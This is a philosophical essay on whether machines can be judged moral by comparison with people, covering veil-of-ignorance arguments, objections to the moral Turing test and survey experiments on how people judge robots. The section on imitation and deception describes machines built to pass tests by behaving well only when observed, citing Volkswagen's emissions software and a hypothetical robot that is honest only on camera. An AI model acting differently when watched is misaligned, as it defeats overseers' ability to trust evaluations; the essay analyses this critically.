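A defender of the veil can apply it to rules about families rather than to single rescues. People who don't know whose children they will be have good reason to want parents who put their own children first, so they might choose a rule that permits this. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that even this justification misdescribed the father's motive. In his version of the case, a man who saves his wife after reflecting that morality permits it in such situations has had "one thought too many".

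Williams's complaint has less force here, because a robot has no daughter. But robots do have owners, and patients who depend on them. If a hospital gives each frail patient a care robot, a patient who might need help getting out of the bath will want his robot to stay with him, even if it could occasionally be a little more useful elsewhere. Behind a veil of ignorance, patients could all agree to a rule that each robot stays with its own patient, because each of them gains from having a robot to rely on.

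A car that always puts its passenger first is harder to justify. Bruno and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which people agreed that a self-driving car should save as many people as possible, but would rather buy one that protected them as passengers. A manufacturer could promise its customers such a car, but pedestrians never agreed to that promise. Someone behind the veil, who might turn out to be a pedestrian, has no reason to give it much weight.

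### Who stands behind the veil

What someone chooses from behind a veil of ignorance depends on whose place she might take. Suppose an army wants a rule for a robot at a checkpoint, where ten soldiers serve and 10,000 people drive through each year. If the robot fires at every car that fails to slow down, it will save one soldier and kill five innocent drivers each year. An officer who imagines that she could be any of the ten soldiers will choose this rule, because it lowers her yearly risk of death by ten percentage points. If she could be any of the 10,010 people, the rule raises her risk, because four more people die each year. An army that consulted only its own soldiers could therefore truthfully say that it chose the rule from behind a veil of ignorance.

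Including everyone the rule affects would solve that problem, but it can be hard to say who they are. Triage software affects future patients as well as tonight's. It also affects people who stay at home, and so don't appear in the hospital's error rates, because they have heard that the software treats patients like them badly.

People behind a veil of ignorance also keep their existing beliefs. If everyone in a country thinks that pain is good for the character, they may choose a triage rule that leaves patients in agony, and not knowing who will be ill won't correct the mistake. Weidinger and colleagues recruited participants in the United Kingdom, and Bruno and colleagues recruited theirs in Italy, so neither study shows what people elsewhere would choose. Weidinger and colleagues call for comparisons between cultures.

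The most awkward question is whether people behind the veil should count the robot among those they might turn out to be. Sending it into the burning house seemed an easy choice because the owner would lose only a machine. But if the robot could suffer, someone who might turn out to be the robot would want to know how much the fire would hurt. People can't use the veil to decide whether to include the robot, because they have to know whose place they might take before they can choose.

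## The case against testing morality by comparison with people

Someone choosing from behind a veil of ignorance cares how a nurse behaves only because the hospital could employ her instead of the program. Some critics of the moral Turing test go further and argue that comparing a machine with any person, even the most scrupulous nurse, is the wrong way to assess its morality.

An objection to testing triage software by comparison with people can show that passing does not prove the software is a moral agent, without showing that a hospital would be wrong to require a pass before using it. The reverse is also possible, where an objection counts against the hospital's requirement but not against treating a pass as proof of moral agency.

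### Imitation and deception

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that any test close enough to Turing's rests on imitation, and is therefore vulnerable to deception and inadequate reasoning and lets a machine behave worse than it could.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a real example of machines built to deceive their examiners. Their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A delivery robot that returned lost wallets only when a camera was recording would pass a filmed moral test in the same way.

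Inadequate reasoning is harder to spot, because the machine may do nothing wrong during the test. Triage software might put heart attack patients first only because most of them arrive by ambulance. Judges would approve of every decision until a heart attack patient arrived by taxi and the software gave them low priority.

A machine can also pass this test while doing less than it could. A receptionist has no time to read the medical records of everyone in the waiting room. Software could read them in a second, but it would still match the receptionist if it ignored them.

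Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with **verification**. Designers would have to build a transparent and accountable process of reasoning that reliably indicates in advance how the machine will act, and examiners would check that process. For triage software, this could work as follows:

1. The hospital states a requirement, for example that no patient with chest pain ever waits behind one with a sprained wrist.
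2. The designers build the software so that it records its reasons for each ranking.
3. An examiner checks that no combination of facts makes the software break the requirement.
4. After an accident, investigators use the record to find the step that went wrong.

If the software considers 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and the examiner can check them all with a computer. No comparison with a person can be this thorough, and a test of 400 pairs would cover at most one combination in 2,600. With 60 facts, however, checking a million combinations a second would take more than 36,000 years, so the examiner would need a mathematical proof about the program instead.

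Large language models are even harder to check because they have billions of adjustable numbers instead of readable rules. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict is based on the morally important facts.

The comparative test can't be criticized for requiring imitation, because a robot doesn't have to resemble a person to pass it. But a machine can still pass while behaving less well than it could.

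A machine could also still deceive the judges, who only read about what it did while someone was recording it. But every test of behaviour has this problem, including a driving test, and one remedy is to watch when the candidate doesn't expect it. For example, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

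Verification can't replace comparison entirely, because it requires a standard to verify against. An examiner might establish that the software lets a pushy patient go ahead of a sicker one in no more than 8 of every 100 busy hours. The hospital still has to decide whether that rate is low enough, and one sensible way is to find out how often the receptionist does the same.

A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a pass alone, but it can rely on one combined with surprise checks and an inspection of the code. Deception is a weaker objection to machine agency than it looks, because a robot that worked out for itself when to behave would have a lot in common with a human swindler, who is certainly a moral agent. If engineers wrote the deception into the program, as Volkswagen's did, they are responsible for it, and the pass shows nothing about the machine.

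### Moral talk and moral deeds

Thomas and Hussain object that the test examines talk rather than conduct. Their objection rests on a distinction between attributing a moral quality to an action and performing the action. If a machine is told that Mr X lied in three situations and replies that this was wrong, it has shown only that it can make a moral attribution.

In the action and comparative versions, however, the judge makes the attribution. At one point Thomas and Hussain say that the interrogator describes actions to the machine and asks for its moral verdict, but neither version works that way.

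The judge still depends on whoever wrote the descriptions, and a manufacturer could invent rescues. But courts convict people on testimony about what they did, and an examiner can check a description against video or the robot's logs.

The objection is most useful against recent research on language models. Participants in the studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated written answers, so their ratings can't show how either model would behave if it ran a hospital queue. The objection doesn't apply to a machine whose job is to give advice, because rating its answers means rating its conduct, as when a chatbot tells a patient that she can safely stop taking her heart pills.

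A hospital that wants software to answer patients' questions can therefore learn something from a test of conversation, but if it wants software to run the queue, it needs evidence of how the software runs queues. Talking well about morality does not prove that the software is a moral agent in either case.

### Acting for the right reasons

Even if a machine always acted well, both in tests and afterwards, some philosophers would deny that it acted morally. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who enlists in a just war for the chance to kill people he hates. He shoots only enemy soldiers whom the rules of war allow him to shoot, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A weapon doesn't hate anyone, so they also imagine a sociopath who follows the same rules without caring whether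 anyone dies, and they think an autonomous weapon is like him.

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. Suppose a nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients tells a family that it is time to stop treatment. They may listen because of what she has been through, and because she will have to live with having said it. A machine could produce the same sentence without having had those experiences or having to live with what it said.

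*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers the best reply to the claim that only a being with feelings can act for moral reasons. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She argues that this takes four capacities, and that an agent could have all of them without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain.

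The agent must be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. These often involve no feeling. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. The agent also needs moral concepts. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, without ever having been in pain itself.

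Next, it must respond to moral reasons. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, the agent must notice this, count it against that route, and be able to change its route because of it. Finally, it needs moral understanding, which Semler explains as a set of abilities, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in its own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. People can understand wrongs they have never felt. For example, many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what its suffering is like.

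The philosopher Carissa Véliz responds to examples like the octopus. She thinks a competent moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Everyone who worries about octopuses has been hurt, so the example can't show that a being that had never felt anything would understand pain. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, because no such being exists. She argues, fairly, that her opponents still have to explain why a small amount of feeling should make all the difference, so the question remains open.

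Purves and his co-authors also argued that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to deliberate morally. Semler replies that this would be a fault in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. A machine doesn't have to follow written rules, and language models mostly learn from examples instead.

Sparrow's point holds up better. Semler thinks an agent without consciousness could deserve praise, although praising it to make it happy would be out of place, as, presumably, would punishing it to hurt it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing future robots, assuming they will have something like beliefs and values, be able to revise them, and learn from experience. Punishment might then improve a robot's behaviour, but it wouldn't give the robot's advice to a grieving family the same weight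 as the nurse's.

Even if Semler is right that machines could be moral agents, the comparative test isn't a good way to find them. An agent that responds to reasons would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. A judge who reads that a robot returned a wallet to its owner before delivering a parcel can't tell whether the robot would have delivered the parcel first if it had contained urgent medicine. The right-reasons objection therefore shows that passing an ordinary test doesn't prove agency. A defender of the test such as Bohn would need a test long and varied enough to reveal how the robot's choices change with the reasons.

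The objection matters much less to a hospital deciding whether to use the software. The hospital should care about the software's reasons where they affect what it will do next, as with the software that relied on ambulances. Bad reasons that would never lead to a bad decision do not harm patients.

Semler accepts that some moral decisions should perhaps be left to conscious agents, but she wants an argument in each case for why consciousness is necessary. A defendant, for example, might think that only someone who can imagine ten years in prison should be allowed to sentence him to it. If he is right, no test result could justify a robot judge. It is much harder to think of such an argument for deciding the order in which a hospital treats patients.

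### Cases the designers did not foresee

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm doubt that any system could pass in every setting. The logic they borrow from Arthur Prior, which represents the future as a branching tree, helps to explain why. Suppose an agent can bring about one of two situations tomorrow, each of which can continue in several ways. The agent has to evaluate these possible courses of events before it can work out what it ought to do, and 30 successive choices between two options produce more than a billion of them. Prior thought it made no sense even to speak of the total consequences of an act, because they depend partly on what other free agents later choose.

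People can't survey a billion futures either. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm acknowledge that humans have to revise their moral reasoning when they meet something new, just as a machine's designers would have to revise its system, and they conclude that this limitation may not disqualify the machine. The reply works as a defence of machine agency, because if getting lost in unfamiliar situations ruled out moral agency, humans wouldn't be moral agents either.

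Comparison with people works less well as a test of software that receives hospital patients, because people and machines can respond differently to cases they don't recognise. If a patient arrives with blue skin and no other symptoms, a receptionist who has never seen this before will probably fetch a doctor. Software that doesn't recognise the case may give him a number and move on to the next patient.

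Suppose 100,000 patients a year come to the desk, and the designers failed to foresee the problems of 100 of them. If the software wrongly sends half of these to the back of the queue, it fails 50 people. If it recognises 90 of the 100 and calls a nurse, it can fail at most 10. It will also call her when it doesn't need to, and if it does this for 2 percent of ordinary patients, she will get five or six unnecessary calls a day. Most hospitals would probably accept that, but they would need to test when the software calls the nurse, which a comparison of ordinary decisions doesn't measure.

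Gerdes and Øhrstrøm themselves separate modelling moral reasoning from making moral decisions, and warn that a system that passes the test might not decide satisfactorily in practice. They suggest adding components that would let it learn from people it trusts, but the system would then need a way to determine whom to trust. Triage software that learned from whoever corrected it most often, for example, might learn from the most forceful person, even if that person's judgment was poor.

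Because of this objection, passing the test can't license software for general use. Good results with adults who walk in from the street don't show that the software can triage children or the casualties of a chemical leak. A hospital can still require software to pass the test before using it for one defined job, provided the software also hands over cases outside that job.

### Competence and performance

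*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is the knowledge or capacity someone has, and performance, which is how they behave when they use it. Its examples are a student who passes an exam by cheating and a student who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, applied the distinction to the morality of language models in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it does so on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, objects to calling models moral experts when nobody has a test for the capacity the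 term implies.

The main difficulty is that a model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training text, which contains the well-known dilemmas and much commentary on them. Haas and colleagues call this the **facsimile problem**. They want examiners to write new cases that mislead a model that relies on resemblance to familiar ones. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, which could happen if the man's own father donated the sperm. A model that only matched patterns might object to incest, although none had occurred.

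They also want examiners to change the details of a case and see which changes affect the answer. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. The day of the week and the season make no difference to whether the lie is acceptable.

If an examiner varies all three, and also asks for the answer either as multiple choice or in the model's own words, there are 2 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 112 versions of one question. A competent model should excuse the lie in the 56 versions with a party and criticise it in the other 56. A model that criticised all 112 would be consistent but would have missed the one detail that mattered. If its verdict changed with the format, as researchers have observed, it would be responding to something irrelevant. Comparing one of the model's answers with one person's would reveal neither fault,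 so a pass based on single answers can't prove moral competence, let alone agency.

Haas and colleagues don't expect a clever test to solve the problem of disagreement between cultures. They suggest that the world may need to work together to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. In summarising their paper, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own.

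Examiners can also look for competence by challenging a model's arguments. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common forms of argument and the critical questions that a good argument of each form should withstand. If triage software argues that a patient can wait because a specialist said so, an examiner can ask whether the specialist examined the patient and whether other doctors agree. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* predicts that a process that only imitates reasoning should fail when someone challenges its individual steps. That may be too optimistic, since a model could learn to imitate good answers to the critical questions too.

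These proposals change what examiners look at, but they don't necessarily remove the comparison with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements. Yet *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), used ethicists as a baseline when scoring how well models identify, weigh and combine morally relevant features.

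*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead. One such condition might be that a model never ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A morally, which an examiner could check without consulting any human. But researchers do not agree on what to measure. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes benchmarks that are based on different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

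May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He and his co-authors argue that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for instance in allocating organs for transplant. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, likewise hold that highly capable systems must be able to understand and respond to moral reasons to operate safely in open-ended environments. No examiner can test every situation a system will meet in open-ended work, so there the competence objection defeats the comparative test as a condition for use as well, unless other evidence supports the test's result. The objection is weaker for a narrow job. If software has sorted a million patients well at the same desk, its record is good evidence that it will sort the next one well, even if nobody knows how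 it works.

Defenders of machines can point out that critics tend to apply the distinction between performance and competence in only one direction. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* observes that researchers doubt a language model's competence when it succeeds, but rarely consider that it might be competent when it fails. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in an experiment may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither, and warns against holding models to standards that humans wouldn't meet.

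Humans might well fail some of these tests. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. Only 22 percent of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. If any inconsistency of this kind disproved moral competence, many people would lack it. An examiner therefore has to decide how much inconsistency to allow, and the obvious way to find a reasonable limit is to ask people the same questions.

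## Whether the same moral norms apply to people and machines

People's answers to the same questions can set a limit for machines only if a good answer doesn't depend on who gives it. The comparative test rests on a similar assumption, because judges have to rank two acts without knowing who performed them. The assumption is often harmless, since emptying a stranger's wallet is wrong whoever does it. But a surgeon may cut a patient open and a visitor may not, even if both would make the same incision. If being a machine also changes what an agent may do, a judge who doesn't know which agent is the machine may rank the two acts wrongly.

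### Prerogatives and special obligations

Most people think they may give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler called this permission an **agent-centred prerogative** in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). In a simplified version, an agent may refuse to help whenever

*M* × *c* > *b*,

where *b* is what other people would gain, *c* is what helping would cost the agent, and *M* is the extra weight that agents may give to their own interests. If *M* were 1, people would have to make every sacrifice that helped others more than it hurt them.

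Suppose a passer-by can free a man trapped under a collapsed wall, but only by letting the wall crush her hand. He would gain 100 units of well-being and she would lose 20. If *M*, the weight she may give her own loss, is 10, she may refuse, because 10 × 20 is more than 100. If she would only bruise her hand and lose 1 unit, she has to help. A robot has no well-being to lose, so its loss, *c*, is zero, and it may not refuse for its own sake whatever the value of *M*.

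People also have special obligations, such as the father's to his daughter at the river, and promises can create them too. Suppose a nurse has promised a dying man that she will stay until his daughter arrives. She may be right to stay even though a patient next door has to wait twenty minutes for painkillers. A robot that has promised nothing and stays only because it is copying her leaves the other patient in pain without the nurse's reason.

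Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, mention in passing that today's autonomous systems have neither agent-centred prerogatives nor special obligations. If they are right, the robot at the wall is in the same position as the one at the burning house and may have to attempt a rescue that a person could refuse. If it walked away as the passer-by did, it would meet the human-level threshold and still do something wrong.

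Strictly speaking, Francis and Karhu don't think a machine can do wrong, because it isn't a moral agent. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson said that a toaster ought to toast bread, but this means only that a toaster is defective if it doesn't. In the same sense, a weapon ought to fire when an authorised officer tells it to, even if the target is a civilian. On this view, calling a machine's act wrong has to mean that it would be wrong for people to program or use the machine to do it.

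This gives an opponent a reply, because those people do have prerogatives. If the wall crushes the robot's arm, the owner has to pay for it. Suppose this lowers his well-being by 2 units. Even with his interests multiplied by ten, the weighted loss is only 20, so the robot should free the man. But suppose the owner is disabled and can't get out of bed without the robot. If being without it would lower his well-being by 15 units, the weighted loss is 150, and he may program the robot to keep clear of the wall. A hospital can likewise promise a dying man that its robot will stay with him, and the robot then has a good reason not to leave.

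The same moral principles may apply to robots and people, with only the facts differing. I find this more plausible than a separate morality for machines. But comparing their conduct is still a problem, because a human passer-by might risk a hand where a robot would risk a repair bill for its owner, and a judge who knows only that an agent walked away can't tell which was at stake.

### When a machine may do what a person may not

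Francis and Karhu's main argument is that machines may sometimes do things that people may not. They reject what they call the **Reduction to Acts Thesis**, which holds that people may program a machine to act a certain way in a situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to act that way in the same situation. Because the thesis refers to an impartial human, it already excludes the passer-by's concern for her own hand, so their objections must rest on something else.

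One objection to applying the same norms to people and machines is that programming a machine can change how other people behave. If the police replaced their hostage negotiators with robots that immediately kill everyone involved in a kidnapping, including the hostages, and every would-be kidnapper knew this, there might be no more kidnappings. Programming the robots this way could then be permissible, but it would be wrong for an officer facing real hostages to order everyone killed. Francis and Karhu think that, for similar reasons, an act can also be permissible for a person but wrong to program into a machine. Paying ransom is a plausible example, since it is permissible for a father to pay to get his daughter back, but robots that publicly promised to pay every ransom would encourage kidnappers.

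They also base an argument on what programmers don't know. In one example, three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have a disease that will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to a different patient and kills the other two. A medical robot can give all three a drug that would save the two who would otherwise die but kill the one who would have lived. The drug lowers each patient's chance of dying from two in three to one in three.

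Once a doctor knows that the disease has taken the form that spares Ali, giving the drug means killing him to save Bianca and Annabelle. Many people would say the doctor must not do this. But the programmers have to decide before anyone knows which form the disease will take, and at that point the drug improves every patient's chances. They really don't know whom the robot will kill, so they don't need to imagine a veil of ignorance.

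To support the programmers' choice, Francis and Karhu imagine that each patient has a separate drug. Ali's drug would halve his risk of death without affecting anyone else, so it seems right to give it to him while nobody knows which form the disease has taken. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs. Giving the original drug has the same result as giving all three patients their own drugs, so it should be permissible too.

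The philosopher Johann Frick's Decomposition Test leads to the opposite conclusion. Frick thinks people may adopt a procedure with several stages, each performed by a person or a machine standing in for one, only if every stage can be justified to each person at the time. When the robot gives the drug, nobody can justify this to Ali. Frick asks readers to imagine an automatic process that chooses ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Every child might have accepted that gamble, but the process still seems monstrous, even if a machine carries it out.

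Francis and Karhu reply with a variation in which pressing a button immediately kills ten children at random. Doctors then learn how to cure the rest by studying the bodies, and none of the children had objected to this use of their bodies. Nobody picks out a child and then kills her, so there is no later stage that could fail the Decomposition Test. Pressing the button still seems just as wrong, which suggests that the test doesn't explain what was wrong with the lottery. They add that if nobody can interfere with the medical robot, no human acts when it gives the drug, so the programmers have to justify only their earlier decision.

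This reply is weaker if someone can still stop the robot. Suppose a nurse is standing beside the off switch when the robot announces that Ali is the one who will die. Leaving it running is then her decision, and she owes Ali a justification. Francis and Karhu suggest either limiting their conclusion to machines that nobody can override or arguing that the fair decision made earlier permits her not to intervene. Few hospitals would want a robot without an off switch, so the first option would leave their conclusion with few uses.

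Even so, the case is awkward for the comparative test. If judges compare the robot that killed Ali with a doctor who refused to kill him, many will call the robot less moral, even though its programmers may have done what all three patients had reason to want.

### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

Psychologists have studied whether people apply the same moral norms to humans and machines. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues reported an early comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015). Across two online experiments, 316 participants read about four miners on a runaway train that was about to hit a wall. Depending on the version, a repairman or a robot could switch the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one other miner.

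Participants generally considered it permissible for the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, but they more strongly expected the robot to do so. They blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three further studies in which people again blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action.

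Later evidence casts doubt on the study's subtitle, which refers to people applying "different moral norms" to humans and robots. Malle and colleagues reported thirteen studies of such dilemmas in 2025. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises them as showing that people apply similar norms to humans and robots but blame humans less for doing nothing. People may therefore be excusing humans rather than applying a different rule to them. They can imagine being too horrified to pull the lever, so they forgive a person who froze, but they don't imagine a robot having that reaction.

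An examiner who asks which agent is "less moral" leaves judges to decide whether to answer by whether each agent broke a moral rule or by how much blame each deserves. When a robot and a repairman both did nothing and the judges know which is which, judges who go by the rule should rate the two about equally. Those who go by blame will probably rate the robot as less moral.

### Value forks

A **value fork** is a difference between what people think a human should do and what they think a machine should do in the same situation. In a talk summary published as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Seminar* (2025), the philosopher Markus Kneer gives the example of a dilemma in which people want a human to follow a moral rule but an AI to maximise overall utility. If such forks exist, an engineer who wants to give an AI human values has to choose between the values people apply to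 each other and those they apply to machines.

People don't always expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans. In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Kneer and Juri Viehoff studied differences in the moral norms people apply to each, including in choices about scarce resources. Chen and Xie report that participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than to say this of a human. For example, if a clinic has enough of a drug to cure either five patients who need small doses or one who needs a large dose, people might accept a doctor who cures the five but want software to hold a lottery. If so, software that copied the doctor would disappoint them.

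Kneer and Viehoff thought forks were unlikely in standard dilemmas where most people favour saving the larger number. Forks seem more likely when the agent has to use someone as a means, for instance by dropping a man in front of a train to stop it. In a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, which Chen and Xie also describe, more participants thought a robot should make this kind of sacrifice than thought a human should.

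Results from the mine-train dilemma are hard to interpret because an agent that obeys the rule against killing also does nothing. People who criticise a robot for leaving the lever alone may dislike the rule or may simply expect a robot to act. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, avoided this problem with a dilemma in which the agent always acts. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three people end up in the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the motorboaters or the fisherman, but not all three.

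Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people tended to judge a robot more favourably for rescuing an innocent fisherman than for rescuing the two people who had caused the accident. In the first experiment, participants marked the robot down for saving the guilty pair but did not mark a human down for the same choice. About 19,000 people in a web survey also preferred a robot that saved the fisherman. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, people instead favoured the robot that saved two. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm is most prominent in the situation, such as saving the most lives or protecting the innocent.

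They also review studies of professional roles that suggest people hold machines to stricter or different standards, rather than simply being hostile to them. In one, participants judged a robot nurse more negatively than a human nurse for forcing medication on a patient, but at least as favorably for refusing to do so. In another, participants blamed a military AI less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile that might kill bystanders. If participants had merely disliked machines, they would presumably have judged the robot nurse and the AI more harshly whatever the machines did.

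### The human, the machine and the designer

Chen and Xie used the mine train scenario again with 1,002 American adults, recruited to resemble the population in sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read about only one agent and said whether it was permissible for the agent to switch the train, and whether the agent should. Those who judged the engineers answered the same questions about programming the robot to switch it.

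| Agent that participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie distinguish three sets of norms that designers could follow to make machines behave morally: those for a *human* in the situation, those for a *machine* in the situation, and those for a *designer* deciding in advance what the machine will do. In the mine example, people judge the repairman, the robot and the engineers by these three sets of norms, respectively. The human-level threshold uses only the norms for the repairman.

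The targets can conflict even if people judge the repairman and the robot the same way. A company might learn that nearly 79 percent of people think a robot should switch the train, and build one that does. When the public hears that engineers programmed it to do this, only about 65 percent might approve of the engineers' decision, even though the robot did what most people thought it should.

The evidence for a separate designer's standard is weaker than it looks from these percentages. On permissibility, the gap between the repairman and the engineers is 8.2 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With about 250 people in each group, the true gap could be from almost nothing to about 16 points. On what should happen, the gap between the engineers and the robot described without mention of its programmers is clearer, at 13.4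 points (*p* = 0.001).

Chen and Xie found no value fork between the repairman and the robot, but their data don't rule one out. Although the permissibility figures are the same for both, the true figures could differ by about eight points in either direction. On whether the agent should make the sacrifice, true support could be anywhere from slightly lower for the robot than for the repairman to about 13 points higher.

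Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect of mentioning the engineers. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, since the engineers' decision covers every train the robot meets, while the repairman's covers only one. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. In 7.6 percent of participants' explanations about the plain robot and 12.4 percent of those about the programmed one, the main theme was that robots shouldn't make such choices. This is tentative support for the second explanation, because a language model helped sort the answers and the analysis was exploratory.

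An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a mine manager who writes the same rule for human repairmen. If people dislike standing rules about whom to kill, they should object to the manager's rule about as often as to the engineers'. If they dislike leaving the decision to a machine, they should object to the manager's rule less often. The manager would have as much time to reflect as the engineers, so time to reflect couldn't explain the result.

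The answers to the two questions didn't always agree either. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said it was impermissible to switch the train but that the agent should switch it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragedy the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. Someone who thinks this way could call the same repairman wrong whether he switched the train or left it alone, so it isn't obvious whom they would call less moral.

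### When an exact copy is less moral

Suppose a beach employs a lifeguard and a robot trained to copy her decisions exactly. On different days they face the same accident, and each rescues two drunk motorboaters while a fisherman drowns. Judges who read anonymous descriptions of the two rescues can't find any difference, so they judge the agents equally moral, and the robot meets the requirement to be no less moral than a human. The first experiment by Sundvall and colleagues suggests that many judges will think worse of the robot than of the lifeguard if they are told which is which.

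Blinding is meant to stop judges from expecting more of an agent because it is a robot, which may be unfair. But hiding which agent is the machine can also hide the fact that decides the case. In the collapsed wall example, suppose a woman and a robot each call for help and stand back while the man remains trapped. If both agents are described only as having "stood back to avoid damage", judges will again call it a tie. The woman, however, was protecting her hand, while the robot was protecting a part that its owner could replace for a small sum. Judges who knew this would have good reason to call the robot's conduct worse.

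If an examiner's description mentions a permanent injury to one agent and a cheap repair to the other, every judge will know which is the robot. The examiner therefore sometimes has to choose between protecting the machine from prejudice and telling judges everything that matters morally.

As with the hospital queue, it would help to have one group set the standard and blinded judges apply it. Here the first group would know which agent is the machine and would give reasons for what each agent owed the trapped man. The judges might still guess which is the robot, but prejudice is less likely to affect their answer to a factual question, such as whether an agent lifted the wall. Prejudice among the people who set the standard would remain a problem, but they would have to state reasons that others could criticise.

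### Whether the differences are norms or bias

Kneer separates the philosophical question of whether people and machines should follow different values from the question of what laypeople want. Surveys can answer only the second. If participants judged female surgeons more harshly than male surgeons for the same mistake, we would not conclude that women have stricter duties, and a harsher judgement of robots needs a justification too.

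Some of the differences look a lot like bias. Every robot in Chen and Xie's experiment had been programmed by someone, but mentioning this in the description lowered the proportion of participants who thought the sacrifice permissible by more than nine percentage points. Either participants forgot that robots are programmed unless reminded, or the reminder itself swayed them. Either way, the two figures do not reflect different norms for two kinds of machine.

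A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge its decisions. According to the review by Sundvall and colleagues, the pattern of blame that Malle and Scheutz found applied only to robots that didn't look human, whereas participants judged humanoid robots more as they judged people. A more human shape doesn't seem to be a reason for a robot to have different duties at the lever. Another study in the same review found that people thought decisions less moral when they came from robots with humanlike faces, so appearance doesn't have a consistent effect that a norm could explain.

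Hristova and Grinberg, in *Should Robots Kill?*, tried to remove the differences that could justify separate norms. They described Keido, a robot from 2050 that looks, thinks, feels and decides like a human but is made of inorganic materials. In different versions of their scenario, Keido, a man called Cyril or an automated system could save five workers from a runaway trolley by causing another worker's death. Participants rated the sacrifice as more permissible for Keido than for Cyril, and blamed Keido less. If Keido really has a human mind, he differs from Cyril only in what he is made of, which seems a poor reason for a different moral rule.

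However, participants may not have believed that a robot could feel as a human does. The study was also small, with 159 people divided among six versions of the story. When asked what the agent *should* do, 70 percent chose the sacrifice for Cyril and 76 percent for Keido, but the difference was not significant. This fits the later mine-train studies, in which people often wanted humans and robots to do much the same thing but judged them differently afterwards.

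Other results look more like responses to morally relevant differences between people and machines. Across nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people opposed machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo found that people judged machines more like humans when they saw the machines as better able to plan and act. Someone who thinks intentions matter morally has good reason to judge a machine by its intentions only if it has some. She may be wrong about a particular machine, but that is a factual mistake that better information could correct.

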